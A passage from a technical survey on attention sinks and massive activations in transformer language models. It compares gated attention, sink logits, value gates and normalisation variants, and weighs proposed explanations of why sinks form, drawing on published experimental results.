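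Clipped softmax did about as well as gating in BERT and the vision transformer, but its cutoff has to suit the length of the text. In six-layer BERT models with maximum lengths from 32 to 256 tokens, it worked well when the cutoff was roughly two to four times the even share of attention, which agrees with the earlier evidence that the cutoff must exceed that share. This dependence on length may also explain why clipping failed in OPT-125m. Attention there is causal, so later tokens can attend to more tokens than early ones, and no single cutoff suits every position, a problem that gates do not have.

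The gate suppressed outliers less completely in a larger model, OPT with 1.3 billion parameters, where the largest activation fell from 428 to 67. Storing weights and activations in 8 bits then raised perplexity from 12.2 to 30, compared with a rise from 12.1 to 990 without the gate. Bondarenko and colleagues measured outliers but did not count sinks, so their results don't show how many heads stop relying on a dominant token.

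### Which gates remove sinks

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, measured both. They trained models with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active for each token, on 400 billion tokens. Their main gate is

$$o_i \leftarrow \sigma(W_g x_i)\odot o_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the normalised hidden state of the current token. The gate can have a separate number for each of the 128 channels of a head's output, or one number for the whole head. Shangwen Sun and colleagues later tested similar gates in their 7-billion-parameter model, including some that do not depend on the hidden state:

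| Gate | 15B model: weight on first token | 15B model: largest activation | 7B model: heads with a sink | 7B model: largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| One number per channel of each head | 4.8% | 94 | 4.5% | 202 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 98 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Constant | 36.4% | 471 | 41.3–44.3% | 1,797–1,922 |
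| Computed from position | – | – | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Computed from the token's embedding | – | – | 31.1% | 1,966 |
| Applied to value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | – | – |
| Limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | – | – |

The similar percentages for the two ungated models are a coincidence, because the figures for the 15B model are the average attention weight on the first token and those for the 7B model are sink ratios. The activation figures are also calculated differently. Qiu and colleagues average the largest value in each layer, while Shangwen Sun and colleagues report the largest value overall.

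Both experiments show that heads need separate gates. A shared gate can weaken the whole attention block for a token, but it cannot turn off one head while leaving another active. The shared gate had 128 values per token in the 15B model and only one in the 7B model. Sinks persisted to a similar degree in both, so extra channels do not make up for the lack of separate gates.

The gate also has to depend on the context to replace the sink. Gates computed from position alone made little difference to the sink ratio. Gates computed from the token's embedding, which is the same wherever the word occurs, lowered it to 31.1 per cent. Only gates computed from the hidden state, which includes information from earlier tokens, brought it below 10 per cent. This is the best evidence so far that a sink's scale factor has to vary with the text, because gates that can distinguish only heads, positions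 or words do not replace the sink.

Finally, the gate has to be able to approach zero. Qiu and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with $0.5+0.5\,\sigma(\cdot)$, which depends on the same hidden state but can never reduce an output by more than half. The first token kept 45.1 per cent of the attention, so a model still needs sinks if its gates can adjust outputs only moderately. The ordinary gates were closed most of the time, averaging 0.116 in the per-channel version and 0.172 in the per-head version. An and colleagues' experiment did not settle whether heads need fine control or just an on-off switch. The limited gate shows that they need something close to an off state, but none of these experiments tested a gate with only two settings.

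In the 7B model, the shared gate and the embedding gate left almost the same share of heads with sinks, but the largest activation was 316 with the shared gate and 1,966 with the embedding gate. This is further evidence that sinks and massive activations can change independently.

### Constant gates and the starting scale

A constant gate gives the model no new ability, because multiplying a channel by the same number for every token has the same effect as rescaling a row or column of the output matrix. Even so, adding the gate lowered the weight on the first token in the 15B model from 46.7 to 36.4 per cent and improved perplexity from 6.026 to 5.917.

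Qiu and colleagues suggest that added non-linearity causes the improvement, but multiplication by a constant is linear. A more likely reason is that the gate's parameters start at zero, where the sigmoid is one half, so the attention outputs start at half their usual size. Gu and colleagues had already found that a smaller starting output, with a correspondingly lower learning rate, reduces the sink ratio without expanding what heads can compute.

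Other sigmoid gates probably also start near one half, so some of their effect may have the same cause. The shared gate lowered the first token's weight by only 6 percentage points compared with the constant gate, whereas the per-head gate lowered it by 29. Qiu and colleagues state that sharing the gate, or applying it to the value vectors, does not reduce attention to the first token. In their figures, this attention falls by more than a third in both cases, but much of the drop may come from the starting scale. The limited gate starts higher, at about 0.75 if its weights are small, which could partly explain its failure.

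### Whether scaling explains the better predictions

In the 15B model, the gates that removed sinks also gave the best predictions, with a perplexity of 5.761 for one gate per channel and 5.792 for one per head. Sixteen extra query heads, which added as many parameters as the per-channel gates, lowered it only to 5.953. In the 7B model, however, perplexity stayed between 10.0 and 10.2 regardless of the gate, so removing sinks does not reliably improve predictions.

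Another of Qiu and colleagues' models is hard to reconcile with the idea that heads need to scale their outputs. They applied RMSNorm to each head's output, and RMSNorm gives the same result for $o_i$ as for $0.05\,o_i$. If the sink's value vector is zero, the normalisation completely cancels the sink's scaling of the output. Yet the model's perplexity was 5.847, better than the ordinary model's.

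A head in that model could still use a sink with a non-zero value, because the head's output would turn towards that value as the sink's weight increased. The head would then write a constant vector instead of nothing, and later layers could learn to ignore that vector. Qiu and colleagues do not report how much attention the first token received in this model. The result shows at least that a model can predict well without direct control over the size of each head's output.

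Gates also make training more stable. Doubling the learning rate of a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters raised its perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20 without gates, but only from 7.29 to 7.33 with them. Sandwich normalisation also restored stability, with a perplexity of 7.41. It leaves most sinks in place, so the stability may come more from smaller activations than from removing sinks.

### Why a gate on value vectors leaves the sink

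Instead of multiplying a head's output, a gate can multiply each value vector before the head adds them up. The decomposition lemma in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, already applied to the lengths of value vectors, shows what this does. With a gate $g_j \ge 0$ for each token $j$ and a positive $Z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}g_j$,

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,g_j\,v_j = Z_i\sum_j \hat a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \hat a_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}\,g_j}{Z_i}.$$

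Because the new weights $\hat a_{ij}$ sum to one, a value gate both redistributes attention among the tokens and scales the result by $Z_i$. For example, if three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and gates of 0.1, 1 and 1, then $Z_i$ is 0.55 and the new weights are 0.09, 0.55 and 0.36. A sink with a value of zero is the special case where its gate is 0 and all the others are 1, which gives $Z_i = 1-a$.

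The factor $Z_i$ depends on the query only through the attention weights. To output nothing, a head must still attend to tokens whose gates are closed, so it still needs a sink. The gate only makes a sink easier to form. In a model with 124 million parameters and a gate computed from each value vector, the first token received 7.1 per cent of the attention, compared with 6.0 per cent without the gate. Its value vector was no longer short, because the gate could close instead. Before gating, the vector was 1.16 times the average length of those of later tokens.

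This may also explain why the value gate in the 15B model cut the largest activation to 125 but left 29.7 per cent of attention on the first token. Massive activations help a head keep the sink's value small, and a gate can do that without them.

A sink logit, by contrast, moves the unwanted attention to a term with no value vector. In a model with 350 million parameters, that term received 53 per cent of the attention. The first token received 0.7 per cent of the remaining attention, compared with 11.1 per cent in the ordinary model.

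*Abstention and Noise Filtering* also reports measurements of gpt-oss-20b, which has learned sink logits. The sink takes 48 per cent of the attention in short-window layers and 34 per cent in layers that cover the whole text. The logits are larger in the full-text layers, as expected if they must offset more visible keys. In six of the twelve full-text layers, the first token still gets 9 to 17 per cent of the attention, but its value vector is at least as long as usual. The paper concludes that these layers use it as content. But the model might use it as a bias, since attention weights and vector lengths alone do not distinguish the two.

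### Abstention and filtering

The lemma suggests that studies of gates may be measuring two benefits together. The first is abstention, a head's ability to withdraw when its query finds nothing relevant. The second is noise filtering, the suppression of a value vector because of its own content. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* separates them by training models with a sink logit, which allows abstention only, and then adding a value gate. The table shows how much each step lowers the loss, averaged over three training runs:

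| Parameters | Sink logit | Added value gate | Value gate's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.0185 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| 50 million | 0.0068 | 0.0065 | 49% |
| 124 million | 0.0052 | 0.0054 | 51% |
| 350 million | 0.0103 | 0.0089 | 46% |

A simpler gate, which depends only on the length of the value vector, added nothing at 10 million parameters but accounted for 45 per cent of the improvement at 350 million. The paper concludes that gating helps small models almost entirely through abstention, and larger ones about equally through abstention and filtering. This would explain why studies at different scales have given different reasons why gates help.

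The trend from 10 to 124 million parameters is fairly clear, but the figure at 350 million is unclear. The sink logit lowered the loss by 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026 in the three runs. The value gate's share of the improvement, calculated separately for each run, is 90, 11 and 81 per cent. All the gains are small compared with total losses of 3.0 to 4.2.

The benefit of the sink logit shrank as models grew from 10 to 124 million parameters, even though the logit's share of attention rose from 12 to 31 per cent. The paper's explanation is that larger ordinary models form better sinks of their own, so an explicit mechanism helps less. If so, an ordinary sink is a reasonably good substitute for abstention in larger models.

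At 10 million parameters, the paper also compares ways of letting heads abstain. Adding 1 to the softmax denominator lowered the loss by 0.016, nearly as much as the sink logit did. A learned sink token, which has its own value vector, lowered it by only 0.0025, within the variation between runs. This suggests that heads benefit from being able to abstain and not from an extra bias, though only in the smallest models.

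A value gate also scales the output by $Z_i$, and the paper counts that scaling as filtering rather than abstention. A control experiment tested the effect of this scaling by applying the length-based gate to the attention weights and then rescaling them to sum to one, which keeps the redistribution but removes $Z_i$. The gates stayed almost fully open, averaging 0.987 to 0.999, and the loss did not clearly improve. The gate therefore helped only when it could reduce the total attention weight as well as redistribute it.

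Still, the value gates did more than scale tokens uniformly. For a given query, the gate values of the tokens it attended to had a standard deviation of 0.09 at 10 million parameters and about 0.22 at 50 and 124 million. A gate used only for abstention would scale all those tokens equally. The tokens the gates suppressed most included newlines, full stops, commas and words such as "the" and "and".

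Another test added irrelevant content to the shortest quarter of each head's value vectors. A moderate dose raised the loss of the ordinary 124-million-parameter model by 0.110, but by only 0.021 with a sink logit and 0.042 with the length-based gate. The two mechanisms protect the model in different ways. The model with the sink logit gave the corrupted tokens 20 per cent of its attention, compared with 36 per cent in the ordinary model. The gated model gave them 44 per cent, but reduced their effect by shrinking their value vectors.

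### The same kind of scaling in RMSNorm

The 2026 paper by Qiu and colleagues extends the scaling explanation from softmax to RMSNorm. Both operations divide by a total, so one very large entry shrinks all the others. The paper calls this outlier-driven rescaling.

These large entries occur in the same one or two dimensions for nearly every token, unlike massive activations, which occur in a few sink tokens. Qiu and colleagues call them residual sinks. In Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention, no activation exceeds 38.5, but dimension 1572 is consistently larger than the rest. GPT-OSS also has residual sinks but no massive activations.

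Suppose the ordinary entries of a hidden state have a combined length $L$ and one dimension has a large value $z$. After RMSNorm, the ordinary entries have a combined length of

$$\sqrt d\;\frac{L}{\sqrt{L^2+z^2}}$$

instead of $\sqrt d$. If $z$ is three times $L$, they shrink to 0.32 of their usual size. The large value itself then almost disappears, because the learned gain for its dimension is tiny. In a gated model with 24 billion parameters, dimension 304 was the residual sink, and its gain fell as low as 0.004, while most other gains were close to 1. This resembles an attention sink, which takes a large share of the softmax denominator but has a small value vector.

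The formula also shows a possible use for a large constant entry. Ordinary RMSNorm removes all information about the length of a hidden state. With $z$ fixed at 30, the factor is 0.32 when $L$ is 10 and 0.55 when $L$ is 20, so the output keeps some of that information. An attention sink likewise provides a fixed point of comparison for the other logits. Qiu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the normalised length that falls as the outlier's share grows, but they do not measure how much the factor varies between tokens. If it hardly varied, the learned gains could apply the same scaling.

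Their experiments use models of 2 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens:

| Attention | Other change | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Softmax | Sigmoid in feed-forward blocks | 1,300 | 1.975 |
| Softmax with gate | None | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Softmax with gate | Values limited to 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| Softmax with gate | Values limited to 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
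| Softmax with gate | Sigmoid in feed-forward blocks | 800 | 1.955 |
| Softmax with gate | PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Softmax with gate | GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |
| Linear | None | 510 | 1.933 |
| Linear | GatedNorm | 110 | 1.929 |

The gated models train without diverging under limits that made ungated training diverge. Stability therefore seems to depend mostly on the large values that attention needs, and less on residual sinks.

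The feed-forward comparison replaces SiLU with a sigmoid, which makes it harder for the feed-forward blocks to produce large values but sets no hard limit. This raised the loss by 0.011 in the ungated model and lowered it by 0.002 in the gated one. As the hypothesis predicts, smaller outliers raised the loss only in the model that had no other means of scaling. However, the differences are small, and Qiu and colleagues do not show how much the loss varies between training runs.

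Linear attention, which has no softmax, also eliminated massive activations but not residual sinks. This fits the idea that softmax causes massive activations and RMSNorm causes residual sinks. But Qiu and colleagues used Gated DeltaNet, a version of linear attention that also contains gates, so the result does not isolate the effect of removing softmax.

PreAffine and GatedNorm are the counterparts of a sink logit and an attention gate. PreAffine multiplies each dimension by a learned number before RMSNorm:

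$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\lambda\odot h_i)$$

The model can then keep the hidden state moderate and produce the large value from $\lambda$. In the 24-billion-parameter model, the rescaling had moved into the parameters. One entry of $\lambda$ reached 7.19, and the gain after normalisation in the same dimension was only 0.06.

GatedNorm instead multiplies the output $y$ of RMSNorm by a gate computed from $y$ itself:

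$$y' = \sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1 y)\big)\odot y$$

The matrices pass through only 16 intermediate numbers, so the gates together add 3.7 million parameters to the 2-billion-parameter model. With GatedNorm, the residual sink in the 24-billion-parameter model largely disappeared, and the smallest gain rose to 0.73. The average benchmark score rose from 52.7 to 54.8. When weights and activations were compressed to 4 bits, the scores were 50.9 without GatedNorm and 53.4 with it.

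A version of GatedNorm with a single number for the whole vector reduced residual sinks about as much as the full version, but its loss stayed close to the baseline. A simple scale factor is therefore enough to make the outliers unnecessary. The full version's better predictions seem to come from controlling each dimension separately.

Qiu and colleagues also replaced RMSNorm with DynamicTanh, which cannot rescale one dimension according to another. The model trained only at the lowest of four learning rates, 0.0005, where its loss was 2.216. Adding a gate to attention lowered the loss to 2.041, and adding another gate after each DynamicTanh layer lowered it to 1.969. Qiu and colleagues take the results as evidence that rescaling is essential to training.

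That conclusion is too strong, because the DynamicTanh model from Shangwen Sun and colleagues did well without gates. They trained it at a learning rate of 0.0003, lower than any that Qiu and colleagues tried. Rescaling may therefore be necessary only for stable training at high learning rates. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain why training needs rescaling.

### A gate that did not close

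*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* tries to reproduce the effect of per-channel gates in models with about one million parameters. The models had eight layers and were trained for 1,500 steps on the synthetic task of finding a value hidden among 96 tokens. Average attention to the first token was 31.6 per cent without gates and 26.1 per cent with them.

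The difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. Three ungated models that differed only in random seed gave the first token 45.5, 8.9 and 40.5 per cent of their attention. The paper rightly calls the comparison inconclusive. The gates did roughly halve the largest activation, from 75 to 36.

The paper attributes the failure to gates that had not learned to close. Their average value was 0.686, compared with 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' 15B model. Short training may not fully explain this. Sigmoid gates with small starting weights begin near 0.5, and if these gates did too, they opened during training. Closing them may have had little benefit for the task. Adding gates was also not enough in Bondarenko and colleagues' small BERT models, where strong outliers remained when the gates started almost fully open.

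### What the gates depend on and what a sink depends on

The successful gates depend on the current token's hidden state. A sink's scale factor, $\sigma(\ln R - s_{\text{sink}})$, also depends on the keys of all the other visible tokens through $R$. The hidden state contains information from earlier layers, so a gate can often predict whether any visible token will be relevant to a head, but it does not respond directly to how well the query matches the keys.

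The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B shows the difference because it is in the first layer, where a token's hidden state contains only its own embedding. A gate there could not respond to whether the preceding token is an apostrophe, whereas the sink's factor changes when the query matches the apostrophe's key. A gated model would have to keep a sink in such a head or move the task to a later layer. Such heads may account for some of the sinks that remain in gated models, but the published averages do not show which heads have them.

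A sink logit has nearly the opposite limitation, since its factor responds to the keys but its threshold is constant. It still removes the sink from the first token in small models. Because two substitutes with different inputs can both replace a sink, the experiments do not show which information the original factor used. A model may also reorganise its heads during training to suit whichever substitute it has.

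The two kinds of factor should behave differently as the context grows. More visible keys increase $R$ and weaken the sink's control, but they do not directly change a gate. Qiu and colleagues extended the context of two models, one gated and one ungated, from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens by adjusting their position encodings without further training. On RULER, a test of long-context tasks, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens and the ungated model scored 31.7.

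However, the ungated model's score also fell more at 4,000 tokens, where the number of keys was the same as before. It lost 6.0 points, compared with 2.4 for the gated model. The new position encodings change the logits, and therefore the sink's factor, even in short texts. Part of the gated model's advantage must come from this change and not from the number of keys.

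## Other causes and other functions proposed for dominant tokens

Sigmoid attention and gates both change the attention formula. Other experiments keep softmax and change only the size of the heads or the way the model trains, and these changes can reduce the sink ratio from 46 per cent to almost zero. The fixed sum of softmax weights therefore does not produce sinks by itself. Several researchers have also proposed that sinks do something other than scale a head's output.

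### Small heads rarely form sinks

Shangwen Sun and colleagues varied the number and size of the heads in their Llama-style model:

| Heads | Dimensions per head | Perplexity | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 | 11.3 | 4.1% |
| 32 | 32 | 10.5 | 27.9% |
| 32 | 128 | 10.1 | 46.0% |
| 512 | 8 | 10.7 | 11.0% |
| 128 | 32 | 10.3 | 41.1% |
| 16 | 256 | 10.1 | 52.1% |

In the first three rows, larger heads also mean more attention parameters. In the last three rows, the total stays at 4,096 dimensions, and larger heads still form more sinks. The number of heads matters less. Using 8 heads instead of 32, with 128 dimensions each, lowered the ratio only to 37.1 per cent.

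Their explanation is geometric. A larger head has more room to keep the sink's key apart from the other keys, so queries can match one without matching the rest. The size of the logits may also contribute. If the entries of a query and a key have root mean squares $r_q$ and $r_k$, and $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors, the logit is

$$s_{ij} = \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; r_q\, r_k \cos\theta.$$

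With query and key entries of typical size 1, a logit cannot exceed 2.8 in a head of 8 dimensions but can reach 11.3 in a head of 128. A token needs a logit gap of about 3.3 to pass the usual threshold at 64 tokens. Small heads are therefore at a disadvantage, but they can still form sinks because training can enlarge the entries.

Gu and colleagues report that the multi-head design does not affect whether sinks emerge. The table is consistent with this, since even heads of 8 dimensions form a few sinks. Softmax makes every head distribute a full unit of attention weight, but it does not force the head to concentrate that weight on one token, and most of the small heads do not.

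### Training determines whether and where sinks form

Sinks are absent at the start of training. In Gu and colleagues' 60-million-parameter models, they appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000. They disappeared when the models trained for the same number of steps on much less text. Weight decay encourages sinks but is not necessary for them, since the sink ratio was still 15.2 per cent without it. With extreme weight decay the ratio fell to 0.01 per cent, but that model had barely learned to predict text.

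The learning rate has a similar effect at 7 billion parameters. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found sink ratios of 18.6 per cent at a rate of 0.000075, 51.5 per cent at 0.0006 and 39.2 per cent at 0.0012. Doubling the training data raised the baseline's ratio from 46.0 to 63.3 per cent. They suggest that the ratio indicates how well optimisation is going, but when they kept the learning rate constant instead of letting it decay, the ratio rose to 56.8 per cent while perplexity worsened from 10.1 to 10.7.

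The training data can also move the sink. Gu and colleagues replaced the first token of every training text with a random one, and 27 per cent of heads still had a sink there. When they randomised the first two tokens, 14 per cent of heads had a sink at the second token and 2 per cent at the first. Putting the same token second or third in every training text moved the sink to that position. Kiya and colleagues moved the start-of-text token of a trained Llama-2-7B to position 16. About 76 per cent of heads then had a sink there, and 92 per cent still had one at position 1.

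Position encodings have much less influence. Kiya and colleagues found that changing the rotary encoding of the first token's key hardly weakened the sink, though they did not change the queries' encodings. Gu and colleagues trained a model with no position encoding, and its ratio was 20.4 per cent, compared with 18.2 per cent with rotary encoding.

A more important factor is that the first token attends only to itself, as the experiments with forced self-attention showed. This is the only position where softmax fixes the attention weight, because a single visible token must receive a weight of one. That helps to explain why the first token is easy to turn into a sink, but not why later tokens attend to it.

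### Which predictions count towards the loss

Shangwen Sun and colleagues also changed which positions in a text contributed to the training loss:

| Positions in the loss | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
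| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

They conclude that most sinks arise from training on short contexts. But they measured the sink ratio on texts of 64 tokens, and the models in the last three rows were never trained to predict tokens that early in a text. The low ratios may mean only that heads did not learn to manage their output at those positions. The very large activations suggest that some part of the network still used the affected tokens, perhaps at later positions. Measuring the attention weights of queries beyond position 2,048 would settle this.

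A smaller experiment restricted the loss even further. The ungated retrieval model in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* gave the first token 31.6 per cent of its attention when it was trained to predict every token in the text, including the answer. When only the answer counted towards the loss, the first token received 4.9 per cent. A causal head that spread its attention evenly over 96 tokens would give the first token 4.4 per cent on average, so the model trained only on the answer had practically no sink.

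The paper concludes that the training objective, not the architecture, produces the sink. The objective's role is plausible, because a head benefits from writing nothing only at positions where a useless update would raise the loss. But the model with one scored answer per text also had far fewer predictions to learn from, and poorly trained models tend to lack sinks anyway. Both models retrieved the right value in about a third of cases, compared with a quarter for picking a value from the text at random.

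The second half does not follow, because both models used softmax. Sigmoid attention removes sinks without changing the objective, so the objective and softmax's fixed sum both matter. It is therefore more accurate to say that softmax makes a sink useful when the loss covers positions where a head has little to add, and that one then tends to form during training if the heads are large enough.

### Limiting how far information spreads

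Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks prevent over-mixing. Attention averages information from different tokens, and repeated averaging over many layers can make their hidden states nearly identical. Longer contexts worsen this by spreading attention over more tokens.

They measure mixing by how much a small change in the initial vector of token $i$ can alter the final vector of token $j$ after $L$ layers:

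$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert \;\le\; C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i\to j}\;\prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$$

Here $C$ limits how strongly any layer can amplify its input. A path is a sequence of tokens through which the change can travel, one step per layer. For each step, $\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$ is the total attention weight over all heads, plus a term for the residual stream if the change stays on the same token. The bound leaves out the effect of the change on the attention weights.

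A sink shrinks the products in this formula. If every head has a scale factor of 0.1, a change that moves between ordinary tokens three times shrinks by a factor of 1,000. The change cannot pass through the first token instead, because the first token never attends to later ones. The argument therefore does not depend on the sink's value vector. Preventing over-mixing is the effect of this same scaling over many layers.

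To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the hidden states when they left out the start-of-text token. But removing that token can also damage the model, as well as removing a sink. In one of their 120-million-parameter models, which was always trained with a start token, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Similar damage could explain the extra spread in Gemma.

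Over-mixing should be worse in deeper models and longer contexts, so the account predicts more sinks in both. At a threshold of 0.8, the sink ratio rises with size among the Llama 3.1 models, which have 32 layers at 8B and 126 at 405B. But among the five model families that Gu and colleagues compared, only Pythia tended to have more sinks at larger sizes. Their lower threshold of 0.3 may hide a trend in some families, since LLaMA3-8B's sink ratio is already close to the maximum.

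The evidence on context length is also divided. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each. Sinks were almost absent with contexts of 128 tokens and became more common with longer contexts, then levelled off, although validation losses were similar. In the 7-billion-parameter models, however, the ratio was only slightly higher with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens (46.0 per cent) than with contexts of up to 256 (42.1 per cent).

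Over-mixing cannot be the only reason for sinks, because they also form in the one-layer models of Guo and colleagues and of Ran-Milo, where mixing cannot accumulate across layers. In deep models, over-mixing may still be one reason why writing nothing is useful.

### Favouring nearby text

Apart from the sink, sink heads attend mainly to tokens close to the query. Shangwen Sun and colleagues infer that sinks bias these heads towards short-range dependencies by reducing the influence of distant text.

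A sink leaves the relative weights of the other tokens unchanged, so any preference for nearby text must come from those tokens' logits.

The sink can still help such a head when nothing nearby is relevant, by shrinking the average of distant tokens that the head would otherwise write. This version of the short-range account is an application of the scale factor, and it is plausible for many heads.

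The main evidence for this account is that the sink ratio falls when early positions do not count towards the loss, but that result has the measurement problem already described. The model with contexts of at most 256 tokens also fits the account poorly, because 42 per cent of its heads had sinks even though it had little distant text to ignore.

### Storing surplus attention

Gu and colleagues describe the sink as a key bias, a fixed key that takes surplus attention without contributing to the output. They tested this by adding learned keys or values to each head:

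| Addition to each head | Heads with a sink on the addition | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Key and value | 72.76% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| Key, with a value of zero | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Value only | – | 17.53% | 3.73 |

A learned key with a value of zero is enough to replace the first token. The model with this key had no massive activations, whereas the model with an added value did. The five GPT-2 models of An and colleagues did not include this comparison. Sun and colleagues had found that a fixed key and value of zero did not prevent massive activations, but their key always has a logit of zero. With a learned key, the model can set the threshold, and a scale factor without any bias then prevents massive activations, at least at 60 million parameters.

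They also gave the extra key a fixed, non-zero value. When this value had a length of 1, 70 per cent of heads still had a sink on the extra key. When it had a length of 20 and the same direction, only 1.5 per cent did, and sinks returned to the first token in 26 per cent of heads. The loss hardly changed. Heads in these models therefore rarely form a sink on a key whose value is fixed and large, which is hard to explain if the sink's purpose is to add content.

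"Storing surplus attention" and "scaling the output" describe the same mechanism with different emphases. The word "surplus" suggests that the exact amount is unimportant, whereas in the scaling account the amount matters because it varies with the context. The experiments with key biases do not distinguish between the two accounts, because a learned key allows both.

### Tagging and broadcasting

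Other accounts require the sink's value vector to have an effect. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) proposes a "catch, tag and release" mechanism. A sink catches the attention of a group of tokens, its value vector adds the same tag to all of them, and a later layer uses the tag to recognise the group.

They construct a two-layer model that does this. The model reads a list of numbers containing one separator and must output the average of the numbers after it. Each number $x$ becomes the vector $(x, -1)$, and the separator becomes $(0, -s)$ with a large $s$. The computation then takes three steps:

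1. In the first layer, the later numbers put nearly all their weight on the separator, because its logit is $s$ and the others do not grow with $s$.
2. The value matrix turns the separator into $(0, s)$. Adding this to the residual stream gives the later numbers a second entry of about $s-1$. The earlier numbers and the separator end up with about 0.
3. The second layer attends to tokens with a large second entry and averages their first entries.

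As $s$ grows, the output approaches the exact average. Zhang and colleagues state that tasks such as averaging require the mechanism, but the theorem proves only that the mechanism works and does not rule out other solutions.

Zhang and colleagues examined one head in layer 3 of Phi-3 Medium that has two sinks. The head's outputs formed two clusters according to which sink each token attended to, and they saw a similar grouping in layer 17. Tagging would produce this pattern, but tokens that attend to the same sink are often neighbours in the text, and neighbours may resemble each other for other reasons.

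Zhang and colleagues also removed half the weights of Phi-3 Medium with three pruning methods. One method, OATS, keeps a low-rank part of each matrix, which they link to sinks. The three pruned models did about equally well on MMLU without examples in the prompt, but the OATS model increasingly outperformed the other two as the number of examples rose to five. They attribute this to tags that separate one example from the next. But the pruning methods differ in many other effects, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tagging.

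Fesser and colleagues more cleanly demonstrate a related function, broadcasting, in which a sink sends the same information to every token. They trained a two-layer model to find one source token and add a transformed copy of it to all positions. Both layers formed strong sinks on the source, whose value vector was as long as those of other tokens. When they replaced this vector in the second layer with one from another text, the output shifted towards that text's message, with a cosine similarity of 0.94.

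In trained vision transformers, by contrast, the value swaps suggested that sinks with value vectors of ordinary length add a constant vector instead of information about the image.

A gate can replace no-op sinks, which scale attention, but not broadcast-like sinks, which add a shared vector. In a vision transformer that Fesser and colleagues trained, gating reduced no-op sinks from 0.25 per image to none but increased broadcast-like sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. Adding another pathway for sharing information and penalising shared output from attention reduced broadcast-like sinks to 0.53.

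In a causal language model, the first token cannot broadcast information about the rest of the text, because it attends only to itself. It can at most add a constant tag to the tokens that attend to it, and the only information is then which tokens are tagged. An and colleagues built a context-dependent bias into GPT-2 that lets each head tag tokens without the first token, but massive activations still formed. Tagging is therefore an unlikely explanation for sinks on the first token.

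Zhang and colleagues suggest that their mechanism applies to later sinks, and that other accounts are correct for the first token. Punctuation and similar tokens can attend to the preceding text, so they have information to pass on. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) likewise finds sinks in some language models that differ fundamentally from those on the start token. It is still unclear why they emerge and whether they affect the generated text.

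### A geometric reference frame

According to *What are you sinking?* (2025), a model needs stable reference points to relate vectors in a space of many dimensions. Without them, distances and directions between tokens would be ambiguous. Training therefore settles on a few tokens that anchor the coordinate system, and these become sinks.

Su and colleagues group this with several similar accounts under the name "geometric anchoring". They describe one line of work that treats tokens as more informative when their vectors are nearly at right angles to the sink's. This is useful for choosing which tokens to process, but the relationship would also hold if the sink were just a token without content.

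*What are you sinking?* also defines a sink more loosely than usual. A token typically qualifies if its attention weight is above the 90th percentile for 30 to 50 per cent of queries. In a long text, a weight can be in the top tenth and still be tiny, so this definition can include tokens that hardly scale a head's output.

The account could mean that the sink's key is the reference point. This agrees with scaling, since the sink's nearly constant logit is the threshold against which the head compares all other matches. It could also mean that other tokens must copy something from the sink to locate themselves, in which case the sink's value vector has to matter. Setting the first token's value vector to zero did no harm in the heads with the strongest sinks in Qwen3-8B, which counts against the second meaning in those heads. Models with sigmoid attention predict text about as well without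 any sink, so a reference token is not essential for relating vectors.

### Compressing the hidden states

In the middle layers of many language models, the hidden states of a text seem to collapse into a few directions. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* attributes this to massive activations. The proof concerns the matrix $X$ whose rows are the hidden states. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first row and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the others. Then the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ satisfies

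$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R,$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other rows align with the first. This follows from projecting every row onto the first row's direction, because $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest sum of squared projections that any direction can give.

For example, if the first token has a length of 1,000 and 100 other tokens each have a length of 20, one direction accounts for at least 96 per cent of the total squared length. The measured entropy of the matrix is then very low, which the paper calls compression.

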